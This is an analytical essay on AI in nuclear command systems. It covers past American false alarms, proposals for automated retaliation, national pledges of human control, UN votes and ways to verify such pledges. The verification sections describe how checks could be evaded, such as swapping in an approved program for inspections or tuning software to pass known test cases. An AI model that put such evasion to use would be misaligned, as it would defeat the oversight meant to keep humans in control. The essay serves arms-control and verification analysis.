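American standards were demanding during the Cold War too, yet the United States fielded warning computers with serious faults. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the alarm false within minutes. The contents of a training tape had reached the live warning system and caused the alarm.

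The next failure came in the early hours of 3 June 1980, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's own screens showed no attack. The false warning happened again three days later, and engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

The chip was in a device that passed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To show that the line was working, the device constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos. The device did not check that the message it sent matched the data it received. Engineers later added this check and changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack.

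Both alarms grew out of crew training or equipment testing. This matters for AI because running a new program silently alongside the old one is among the best ways to measure its false alarms, but it's safe only if nothing can pass between them. After 1979 the Air Force built a site for testing software away from the live computers.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the warning system had also produced 3,703 lesser alarms in 18 months. Officers dismissed most as routine, but 147 were serious enough to need an assessment of whether an attack was under way. That is about two a week, and none was a real attack. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote after the 1979 alarm that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

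It is hard to blame a race for either failure. Congress's auditors concluded in 1981 that poor management was largely responsible, including a decision to make NORAD use standard Pentagon computers that didn't suit its work. Bureaucracy seems to have done as much damage here as it did to Oko, the Soviet satellite system that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983.

The two countries' records are hard to compare directly because the number of known false alarms partly reflects how open each government was. The American press reported the 1979 alarm almost at once, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about it. The Soviet government kept the 1983 alarm secret for years. Still, the American cases show that states that are neither poor nor careless can put faulty warning systems into service. In both countries, people caught the error by looking for evidence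 from a separate sensor.

### An American dead hand

Some American strategists have wanted to rely less on people at this stage. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the magazine War on the Rocks that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time available for a presidential decision. They warned that the president might not have time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send an order before the command system was destroyed. They discussed other remedies, including greater reliance on retaliating after an attack and a policy of striking first, but preferred an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select from responses decided in advance and direct the forces.

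Critics replied within weeks. Shanahan, then still at the Pentagon, said he supported military AI as strongly as anyone but would pause only on nuclear command. Others objected that an AI system would have no real attacks to learn from and that an enemy might deceive it. American missile submarines at sea also weaken the case for automation, because an enemy who destroyed Washington in five minutes would still face retaliation from them. A country with that protection gains very little from automating, as the earlier comparison of attack and accident showed.

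Lowther and McGiffin's answer to the point about submarines is that a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody is left to send it a valid order. The United States has tried to solve this with airborne command posts, a long line of presidential successors and, during the Cold War, launch authority that presidents delegated in advance. These arrangements might fail in a well-planned attack, and nobody outside government can say how likely that is.

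The 1980 alarm shows the kind of error that Lowther and McGiffin's system would have to handle. The false numbers appeared between the warning centre and the command posts that relied on it. An automated system at the command posts would have received the same count of 200 missiles that the officers saw, and it could have detected the error only if its designers had given it a separate line to the sensors. Lowther and McGiffin could reasonably reply that modern designers would do this, but the designers of the 1980 equipment left out a much simpler check.

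No American administration has adopted the proposal, though those who proposed it still defend it. They are Americans writing about their own country, which has the world's strongest missile submarine force. This suggests that fear of a disarming strike can make automation attractive even where the objective case for it is weak.

### Britain and France

Each new British prime minister prepares for the death of the country's leaders by writing "letters of last resort" to the commanders of its Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The letters serve part of the purpose of the Soviet Dead Hand, but they give a commander days or weeks to establish what has happened and rely on the commander to judge whether Britain's government has gone.

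Neither Britain nor France has much use for software that speeds up a launch. Each country keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, so neither needs to launch on warning. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and Britain has said since 1998 that its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. France also has nuclear missiles carried by aircraft, whose crews can turn back before firing.

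However, small forces are more exposed to a breakthrough in tracking. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 90% chance of finding each submarine, had only a 43% chance of finding all eight. It would have an 81% chance of finding both submarines if there were two, and a 90% chance if there were only one. Britain and France therefore have a stronger motive than the United States to use AI for detecting pursuers or planning quieter patrols. Mistakes in that work could be serious, but they wouldn't launch a missile. If the two governments lost confidence in their submarines, building more would take many years, and faster launch wouldn't help a submarine that an enemy had already sunk.

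Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and neither has published much about AI in its own nuclear command. Britain also depends on American choices. The radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which watches for missiles for Britain and the United States, belongs to the upgraded early-warning network that the Pentagon's test office dropped from its oversight list in 2025.

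## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions about them. Most of these promises are one sentence long, and they cover different amounts of NC3. Some apply only to the decision to use a weapon. Others also cover the warnings a leader receives before that decision and the orders that follow it. Governments are most interested in using AI for these warnings and orders.

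### The 2022 formula and its American successor

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three governments promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's comparison of national pledges, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

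"Informing" a decision covers detection, assessment and advice, while "executing" it covers transmitting the order and launching. The word "critical" is vague because each government decides for itself which actions are critical. A government could treat software that filters out false missile tracks as routine, even though the software might remove a real missile's track by mistake and officers would never see it.

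The United States has since changed its wording. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promised that "in all cases" it would keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. It dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the Biden administration's October 2022 version. The change could make the pledge stricter, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough to meet it. The Arms Control Association regards the report as reaffirming existing policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

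"In the loop" is also easier to apply to a launch than to a warning. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. The definition gives no test for software that only supplies information, because such software doesn't attack anything. An officer who forwards combined sensor data with no way to check it might count as in the loop.

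Britain had separately promised in June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and that this would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The statement is unusually frank about the possibility of AI in those systems, but it is weaker than the joint promise because a prime minister who made the final decision would satisfy it, even if software had produced the advice.

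### China accepts a narrower promise

The United States spent much of 2024 trying to get China to match the 2022 promise. In May, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly called on China and Russia to make the same promise, but neither did at the time. In September, China attended a summit on military AI in South Korea but did not endorse the summit's "Blueprint for Action", which repeats the promise's wording about informing and executing decisions.

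On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. China may have agreed partly because the statement covers only the decision itself, and so doesn't limit software in the satellite and radar network China is building. Politics may also have mattered, since both leaders had reason to want an achievement from their last meeting before Biden left office.

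China used different language in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. It called for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This could cover a missile that chooses its own target, but it probably doesn't cover a program that raises an alarm, unless China counts warning software as a relevant weapons system. Responsibility also differs from control, because a commander can be responsible for a machine's mistake without having had any chance to prevent it.

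### Russia objects to the vocabulary

Russia was the last of the five NPT nuclear powers to make a promise specifically about nuclear weapons. Its report to the 2026 conference states that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that human involvement and judgement are decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons". It calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. *Messages from Moscow*, a post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, welcomes the passage and describes it as apparently the first Russian statement of its kind.

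The phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" could cover all of NC3 or almost none of it. The translation is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association uses a machine translation in which the country's leaders exercise "strict oversight", while *Messages from Moscow* quotes a version with "strict control", possibly because the Russian word *kontrol* can mean either. The difference matters for a launch system because a person who oversees it may only be on the loop, not in it.

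Russia's wording would also allow an automatic version of the Dead Hand. If a president switched the system to that mode during a crisis and it later fired, Russia could argue that the president had made the decision when he switched it on. The Biden-Xi wording allows the same argument. The 2022 formula comes closer to ruling out such a system, because detecting the explosions that trigger it is surely critical to informing the launch, and a machine would do that alone.

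In a comment on a 2024 UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". But it opposed putting several common terms into international agreements because, it said, international law doesn't clearly define them. These terms included "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

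Russia is right that these terms are vague. Engineers don't agree on how much explanation makes a program explainable, and a rival could use a vague standard to accuse Russia of breaking it. But Russia's own phrase, "decisive" human involvement, is no better defined. The terms Russia rejects also address most of the known weaknesses of machine learning. Predictability and reliability address brittleness, while traceability and explainability address opacity. An agreement that omitted all of them could require an officer to approve an alarm without requiring that the officer have any way to judge it.

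Russia may have a more specific reason to avoid defining human control. Retired officers have written that the command post at Kosvinsky Kamen can work in an automatic mode, and Russia might have to explain how that mode complies with a precise definition. This is only an inference, and the United States would also face awkward questions if a definition covered the software that advises its planners.

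### The other four states

India and Pakistan have both supported the principle. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" might include raising alert levels or moving warheads, though he did not say so. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a term that Russia wants to keep out of agreements. Pakistan has also endorsed the South Korean blueprint, so on paper its promise is as broad as that of Britain, France and the United States.

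The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for it to promise human control over them. That obstacle doesn't apply to North Korea, which publicizes its arsenal.

The table shows how far each promise reaches. "No limit" means that a state could use AI at that step without breaking its word.

| Promise | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Sending and carrying out the order |
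|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control of "critical" actions | Human | Human control of "critical" actions |
| United States, 2026 | Human in the loop | President | Human in the loop |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No limit | Human | No limit |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Probably no limit | Human responsibility | Human control of "relevant" weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | President | Unclear |
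| India, 2026 | No limit | Human | Probably no limit |
| Pakistan, through the 2024 blueprint | Human control of "critical" actions | Human | Human control of "critical" actions |
| Israel and North Korea | None found | None found | None found |

Even the strictest of these promises would allow a language model to draft every option that the president sees, as long as a person reviewed the drafts. The promises limit what a machine may do without a person, but none sets a standard for how well the machine must work.

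### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23) "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry them out. It also asks states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, such as notifications, which lower suspicion without limiting weapons. General Assembly resolutions like this one aren't legally binding.

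The resolution's demand covers NC3 systems as a whole, so it is broader than any national promise. But it doesn't define human control or oversight, or ban AI from any step.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The Assembly's disarmament committee had earlier approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

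The United States, Britain and France rarely vote with Russia and North Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records other votes on the same day that divided the nuclear-armed states differently.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
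| Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Common roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons | 147, 5, 26 | Russia, China, North Korea |

The United States opposed all three resolutions on AI, although it had voted for a similar text on military AI in 2024. Klare quotes the American explanation that the new text on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The American vote on 80/23 may therefore reflect the Trump administration's general dislike of AI regulation as much as any view about nuclear weapons. A general dislike of AI regulation can't explain the votes of Britain and France, which opposed only the AI resolution that dealt with nuclear command.

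Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarise governments' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers but only abstained. Pakistan complained that the text was too narrow because AI could also create nuclear risks outside NC3. It also complained that the text overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose.

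The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. But this was not a sufficient reason to vote against it. Switzerland made nearly the same criticism, saying the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but still voted in favour. Japan, an American ally, cited the need to balance risks and opportunities and abstained. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records both statements. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over the nuclear-armed states and that they had still not supported it.

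Russia's procedural objection, that the Assembly should wait for a discussion among the nuclear powers, has since become harder to accept. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference ruled out working on nuclear risk reduction through the group of five nuclear powers, their main forum.

The states that voted against the resolution were more likely objecting to other countries setting the standard than trying to let machines launch nuclear weapons. The United States repeated its promise of human control within six months of the vote, and Russia made its first one. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against new expectations about their behaviour, which even a non-binding resolution can create. A government that writes its own promise can also reinterpret or drop it without having to answer to 118 other states.

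The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether states have voted on a successor text. States had another chance to agree on common language at the NPT conference in spring 2026. Flatoff, Liang and Clarke report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* that it ended without consensus, so the American and Russian promises remain separate national statements.

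On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned specifically about AI in command systems. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal adds to the number of governments asking for human control, but it doesn't bind any nuclear-armed state.

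### What was agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua published the full text of their joint declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only the last of its four points is about nuclear weapons. In it, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration doesn't mention AI.

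The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the five NPT nuclear powers jointly repeated it in January 2022. The promised dialogue is newer, and it commits Russia to talk about nuclear risks with two other nuclear powers, months after Russia refused to do so in the group of five. It also includes China, which has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the presidents set no timetable. Putin told journalists afterwards that the declaration's goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

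Presidents Trump and Xi also met separately that day, and they may have reached an understanding on military AI. The fullest account comes from a television interview the next day with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

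"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the two presidents had agreed in September to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If they mean it only as a new name, nothing changes. Read literally, it would exclude the fairly simple classifiers that are most likely to sort missile warnings.

Bessent's versions also differ from each other. "Any military decisions" could include an assessment that an attack is under way, while "major military actions" could not. All of his versions cover a nuclear launch, which is a major action on any reading. But none of them mentions nuclear weapons, and a person who can only press a stop button might count as "involved". Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and was speaking from memory in an interview, so it would be unwise to read much into his exact words.

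The Chinese account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This fits with what Bessent described, but Xi was talking about AI in general, and Xinhua reports no agreement on its military use. Trump confirmed less than his Treasury secretary did. According to Reuters, he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

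The two governments could settle the details in talks they have already planned. In September they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Until they publish a text, the 2024 statement remains the clearest that China and the United States have made jointly about AI and nuclear weapons.

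Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American AI companies to keep their lead. These positions are compatible if the understanding covers only the final order to attack, but they would conflict if it limited the software that helps commanders find targets or assess threats, where a lead in AI could bring a military advantage.

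### What an undefined promise changes

A promise can influence a rival only if it changes what the rival believes. Suppose a government thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival intends to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, and will hold back itself only if that chance is at least 50%. The rival then makes a public promise. If every state that intends to hold back would make the promise, but so would 90% of those that don't, the chance rises only to:

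0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9) ≈ 48%

That isn't enough. If only half of the states that don't intend to hold back would make the promise, the chance rises to 62%, and the government holds back. The value of a promise therefore depends on how much an insincere state would risk by making it. At present it would not risk much. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control. A state that automated too much could keep the software secret and, if someone found out, argue that it had never promised anything so specific.

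Domestic politics can make an insincere promise riskier. An American official who broke the 2026 pledge would risk leaks, hostile questions from Congress and press coverage. Russian and Chinese officials face less of this, so an American promise should be somewhat more credible than the same promise from Russia or China. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because American warning software is classified too, and the Pentagon has cut back the independent office that might have noticed a problem.

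Even a vague promise can help inside a government. An officer who thinks a proposed system goes too far can point to what the president has said, and its proponents then have to explain why it complies. This probably works best against an openly automatic launch system, which would plainly break most of the promises. A promise is less useful against gradual change, such as a warning centre that keeps the same number of officers but gives them less and less to check.

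Vague promises can also do harm if two governments interpret them differently. If American officials learned that Russia had switched on an automatic mode, they might think Russia had broken its promise and prepare for nuclear war. Russian officials might believe that their president's earlier order provided all the human control they had promised.

The promises are most believable on automated launch, where states have the least reason to break them. States are more tempted to automate missile warning, and several of the promises don't rule that out. None of the promises covers software that searches for another country's submarines or mobile launchers, because that software isn't part of the searching state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Yet fear of being tracked this way is a large part of why states are tempted to automate.

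## What inspectors could check

An insincere promise would be riskier if other governments could check it. Washington and Moscow could check many of their Cold War promises because these concerned missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites can count. Their treaties from 1972 onwards also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Promises about software are much harder to check because an engineer can copy a program in seconds, run it on an ordinary-looking computer, or replace it as soon as the inspectors leave. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that making the pledges of human control real would mean understanding how each country's armed forces are integrating AI, which they keep secret.

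Inspectors have sometimes solved hard problems with a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for a computer program, and Fujimoto and Benz know of no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Whether inspectors need to know this depends on what the states have promised.

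### Three things to verify

States could agree that no machine will be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Inspectors would then have to account for every route a launch order can take to a missile, including routes that don't involve AI, because a simple circuit wired to an earthquake sensor could also launch a missile by itself.

States could instead agree to keep specific human steps, such as an officer confirming each alarm. Inspectors could check this more easily, by watching officers take the steps, but it would prove less. A visitor to Russia's command post at Kosvinsky Kamen might see officers at work and still learn nothing about the automatic mode that retired officers have described.

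States could also promise that their software has met an agreed testing standard. This promise matters most for missile warning, where a false alarm could start a war even if an officer is involved at every step. It is also the hardest of the three promises to verify, because inspectors would need evidence of how secret software behaves.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments haven't settled which of these they mean by human control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that states could ban some military uses of AI if it was clear which uses they had banned and they could verify compliance. Neither condition currently holds for nuclear command.

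Imperfect verification can still be useful. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Satellite photographs taken every few weeks are frequent enough to catch a state building 100 silos, because construction takes years. But the same state might need only minutes to switch a launch system to another mode, and inspections can't meet Nitze's standard for such a fast change unless something slows the cheater down.

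### Watching from outside

Satellites can show that a state has built a command post or moved its launchers, but not what the computers inside do. Allison and Herzog describe a similar limit in the search for secret nuclear weapons programmes, where monitors look mainly for the large plants that make nuclear material because a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Launch software takes up even less space than such a laboratory.

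Intelligence agencies can learn more by intercepting signals, breaking into networks or recruiting officials. The United States learned how the Soviet command rockets worked partly by watching the 1984 test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but that third parties have trouble checking the results. A government that found an automatic launch system this way might also keep the finding secret to protect its source.

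### Declarations and exercises

Each state could declare where its command posts are, which steps people carry out there and which version of the software the posts use. The state would disclose only what it chose to, but inspectors would have specific claims to check.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an international inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The best-known case is Iraq's large secret programme, which came to light in 1991. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest part. For nuclear command, the weakest part could be an undeclared command post or an undeclared line into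 a declared one.

States could also invite observers to watch a command post handle a practice order. The observers would choose at random which officer refuses to act. If the order went through anyway, they would have found a violation. The host could use dummy codes and targets to keep its real ones secret.

An exercise shows inspectors only how the equipment behaves in the mode selected that day. Repeating the exercise wouldn't help much, because a host with a hidden automatic mode would leave it off whenever inspectors were watching.

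### Visits and sealed-off systems

Under managed access, inspectors can enter a site, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and limit what they bring in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a system without reading all of its software. He designed it for weapons such as drones, but it could work in a similar way for a nuclear command post:

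1. The two states agree on what a machine must not control, in this case the sending of a launch order.
2. The host opens the equipment that does this to inspection, as a "verification zone". It can close off everything else, such as its war-planning software, as a "quarantine zone". Inspectors assume that the closed part contains AI.
3. Inspectors trace every line into the open part. If an instruction to launch can arrive from the closed part, they can't rule out that a machine sent it. If it can come only from a panel that people operate, they can.
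4. Where data has to cross between the two parts, it goes through a checkpoint. This is a short program that might let through target coordinates but block an order to fire.

Under this scheme, inspectors need to understand only where an AI's outputs can go, not the AI itself. The host keeps most of its secrets, but the layout of the room could still reveal something useful for an attack. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) wants hosts to be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that this can work against a determined state when large AI data centres are monitored, and a nuclear command post is at least as sensitive.

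Mittelsteadt admits that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide neatly, so states might have to redesign them. The United States is replacing much of its NC3 anyway, and adding the divisions now would probably cost less than adding them later.

Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the equipment that sends launch orders. Mittelsteadt suggests this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can run AI too, though often more slowly. A small missile-warning classifier might run well on an ordinary processor.

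Inspectors could miss a cable buried in a wall. They also couldn't tell how carefully people use the panel, so an officer who always follows the recommendations on a screen in the closed part would still pass.

### A lock too simple to hide a program

An interlock is a part that blocks a signal until somebody takes a specific action. For a launch order, it could be two key switches on opposite sides of a room, which need no software and let current reach the transmitter only when two people turn them at the same time.

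Inspectors can't fully examine a modern chip. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging, so nobody can rule out hidden circuits. To avoid this problem, they designed a device that checks warheads without revealing how the warheads work and built it from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. The signal doesn't pass through any software or digital chip.

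Inspectors can X-ray, cut open or test any of these parts and compare it with an agreed diagram. Signals that might reveal the warhead's design pass through only 15 of them. Kowitt and colleagues also mention a rival proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose circuits are large enough to examine.

A launch interlock could be much simpler than this. Suppose the host delivers 20 identical units, and inspectors pick 10 at random to take apart before sealing the others in place. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a 50% chance of dismantling it. If the host has rigged four, they have a 96% chance of dismantling at least one.

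Kowitt and colleagues accept that somebody could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave the rules for certifying equipment to future work. The host could also get around a launch interlock by fitting motors to the keys or running a cable around the lock. Seals would show that someone had removed the interlock, but only at the next inspection.

Even so, the interlock would slow a cheater down. Getting around it would take physical work in each command post, whereas changing a software setting could take seconds. Of all the methods here, the interlock comes closest to meeting Nitze's standard for a promise that no machine can launch alone.

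### Commitments to software

A cryptographic commitment lets a state record exactly what a program is today without showing it to anyone. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Mittelsteadt put the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through SHA-256, a common hash function, and got a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or find another file that produces the same string.

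Suppose a launch program contains the single line KEYS=2, meaning that two people must turn keys. If the state handed over the hash of that line alone, inspectors could hash KEYS=1, KEYS=2 and KEYS=3 and see which one matched. The state therefore adds a long, secret random number to the line before hashing it. The numbers and strings in the table below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

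| Occasion | What the state hashes | String that inspectors receive |
|---|---|---|
| January, first commitment | KEYS=2, 738201 | 9f3c |
| June, program unchanged | KEYS=2, 738201 | 9f3c |
| June, program changed | KEYS=1, 738201 | 41d0 |

During a challenge check in June, the inspectors watch the host hash the program again. If the strings match, the program hasn't changed since January, and the inspectors still haven't seen it. The state can also open the commitment by revealing the line and the secret number, so that inspectors can calculate the string themselves. After a false alarm, for instance, a state could do this to prove to its rival which program had been running.

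A match doesn't show that the January program obeyed the agreement. To establish that, inspectors would have to examine the program at the start or see the commitment opened later. Routine maintenance is also a problem, because correcting a spelling mistake or retraining a classifier would change the string as completely as removing a human step would, and the inspectors couldn't tell which had happened.

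Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that the program they hash is the one connected to the missiles. The host could keep an approved copy for inspections and run a different program. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that hashes the code inside the system from time to time and broadcasts the result. He also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint electromagnetic radiation computers give off as they run, which would change if the code changed. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But the radiation also changes as circuits age, and power lines or jamming could interfere with it. Mittelsteadt describes both devices as theoretical.

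Newer research concentrates on civilian data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. A similar recorder on a launch system would be very sensitive, because its records would include the orders themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI, but does not expect tools from industry to be as secure as states demand for arms control.

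### What zero-knowledge methods did for warheads

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted it to a physical object, aiming to let an inspector confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement was real without learning its design.

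The method compares the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. Glaser (2015) describes the main steps:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the image that the reference warhead would produce.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead under test.
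3. A neutron beam passes through each warhead and adds its image to the negative.

If the two warheads are identical, each image cancels its negative and every detector shows about the same count, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake leaves a pattern in the counts. The host could try to hide this by loading one set of detectors with a negative of the fake, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead and expose the trick. The chance of catching a cheating host is therefore 50% after one round and 97% after five.

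The 2014 results came from calculations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports a later experiment in which Philippe and colleagues compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them. Kowitt and colleagues have since tested their simpler electronics using plates of highly enriched uranium in place of a real warhead and plates of depleted uranium in place of a fake.

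None of this applies directly to launch software. A warhead stays in front of the detector during the test, but the host could run another copy of the software elsewhere. Both sides can also agree on what a genuine warhead is, whereas they have no reference program that both accept as safe. If the reference program were faulty, a perfect match would only show that the inspected program had the same faults.

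With a digital zero-knowledge proof, a state could in principle show that a program it had committed to gave a particular answer to a particular test, without revealing the program. But the proof wouldn't show that this was the program in the command post, or that no other route to the missiles existed. As Daley notes, such a proof limits what the inspector learns only under stated assumptions, and it can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

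### Shared tests on each side's own system

States could verify a testing standard by agreeing on a set of test cases, such as simulated launches, sunlight on clouds and failed sensors. Each state would run the cases on its own warning software and report the score, without revealing the software or its real sensor data.

A state that knew the test cases in advance could train its program to pass them, or run a different program for the test. To reduce this risk, each state would first commit to its program with a hash. The two sides would then draw new cases at random from a large pool that both had contributed to, and run them in front of observers. A state could no longer adjust its program to the cases, though it might still keep a weaker or riskier program for daily use.

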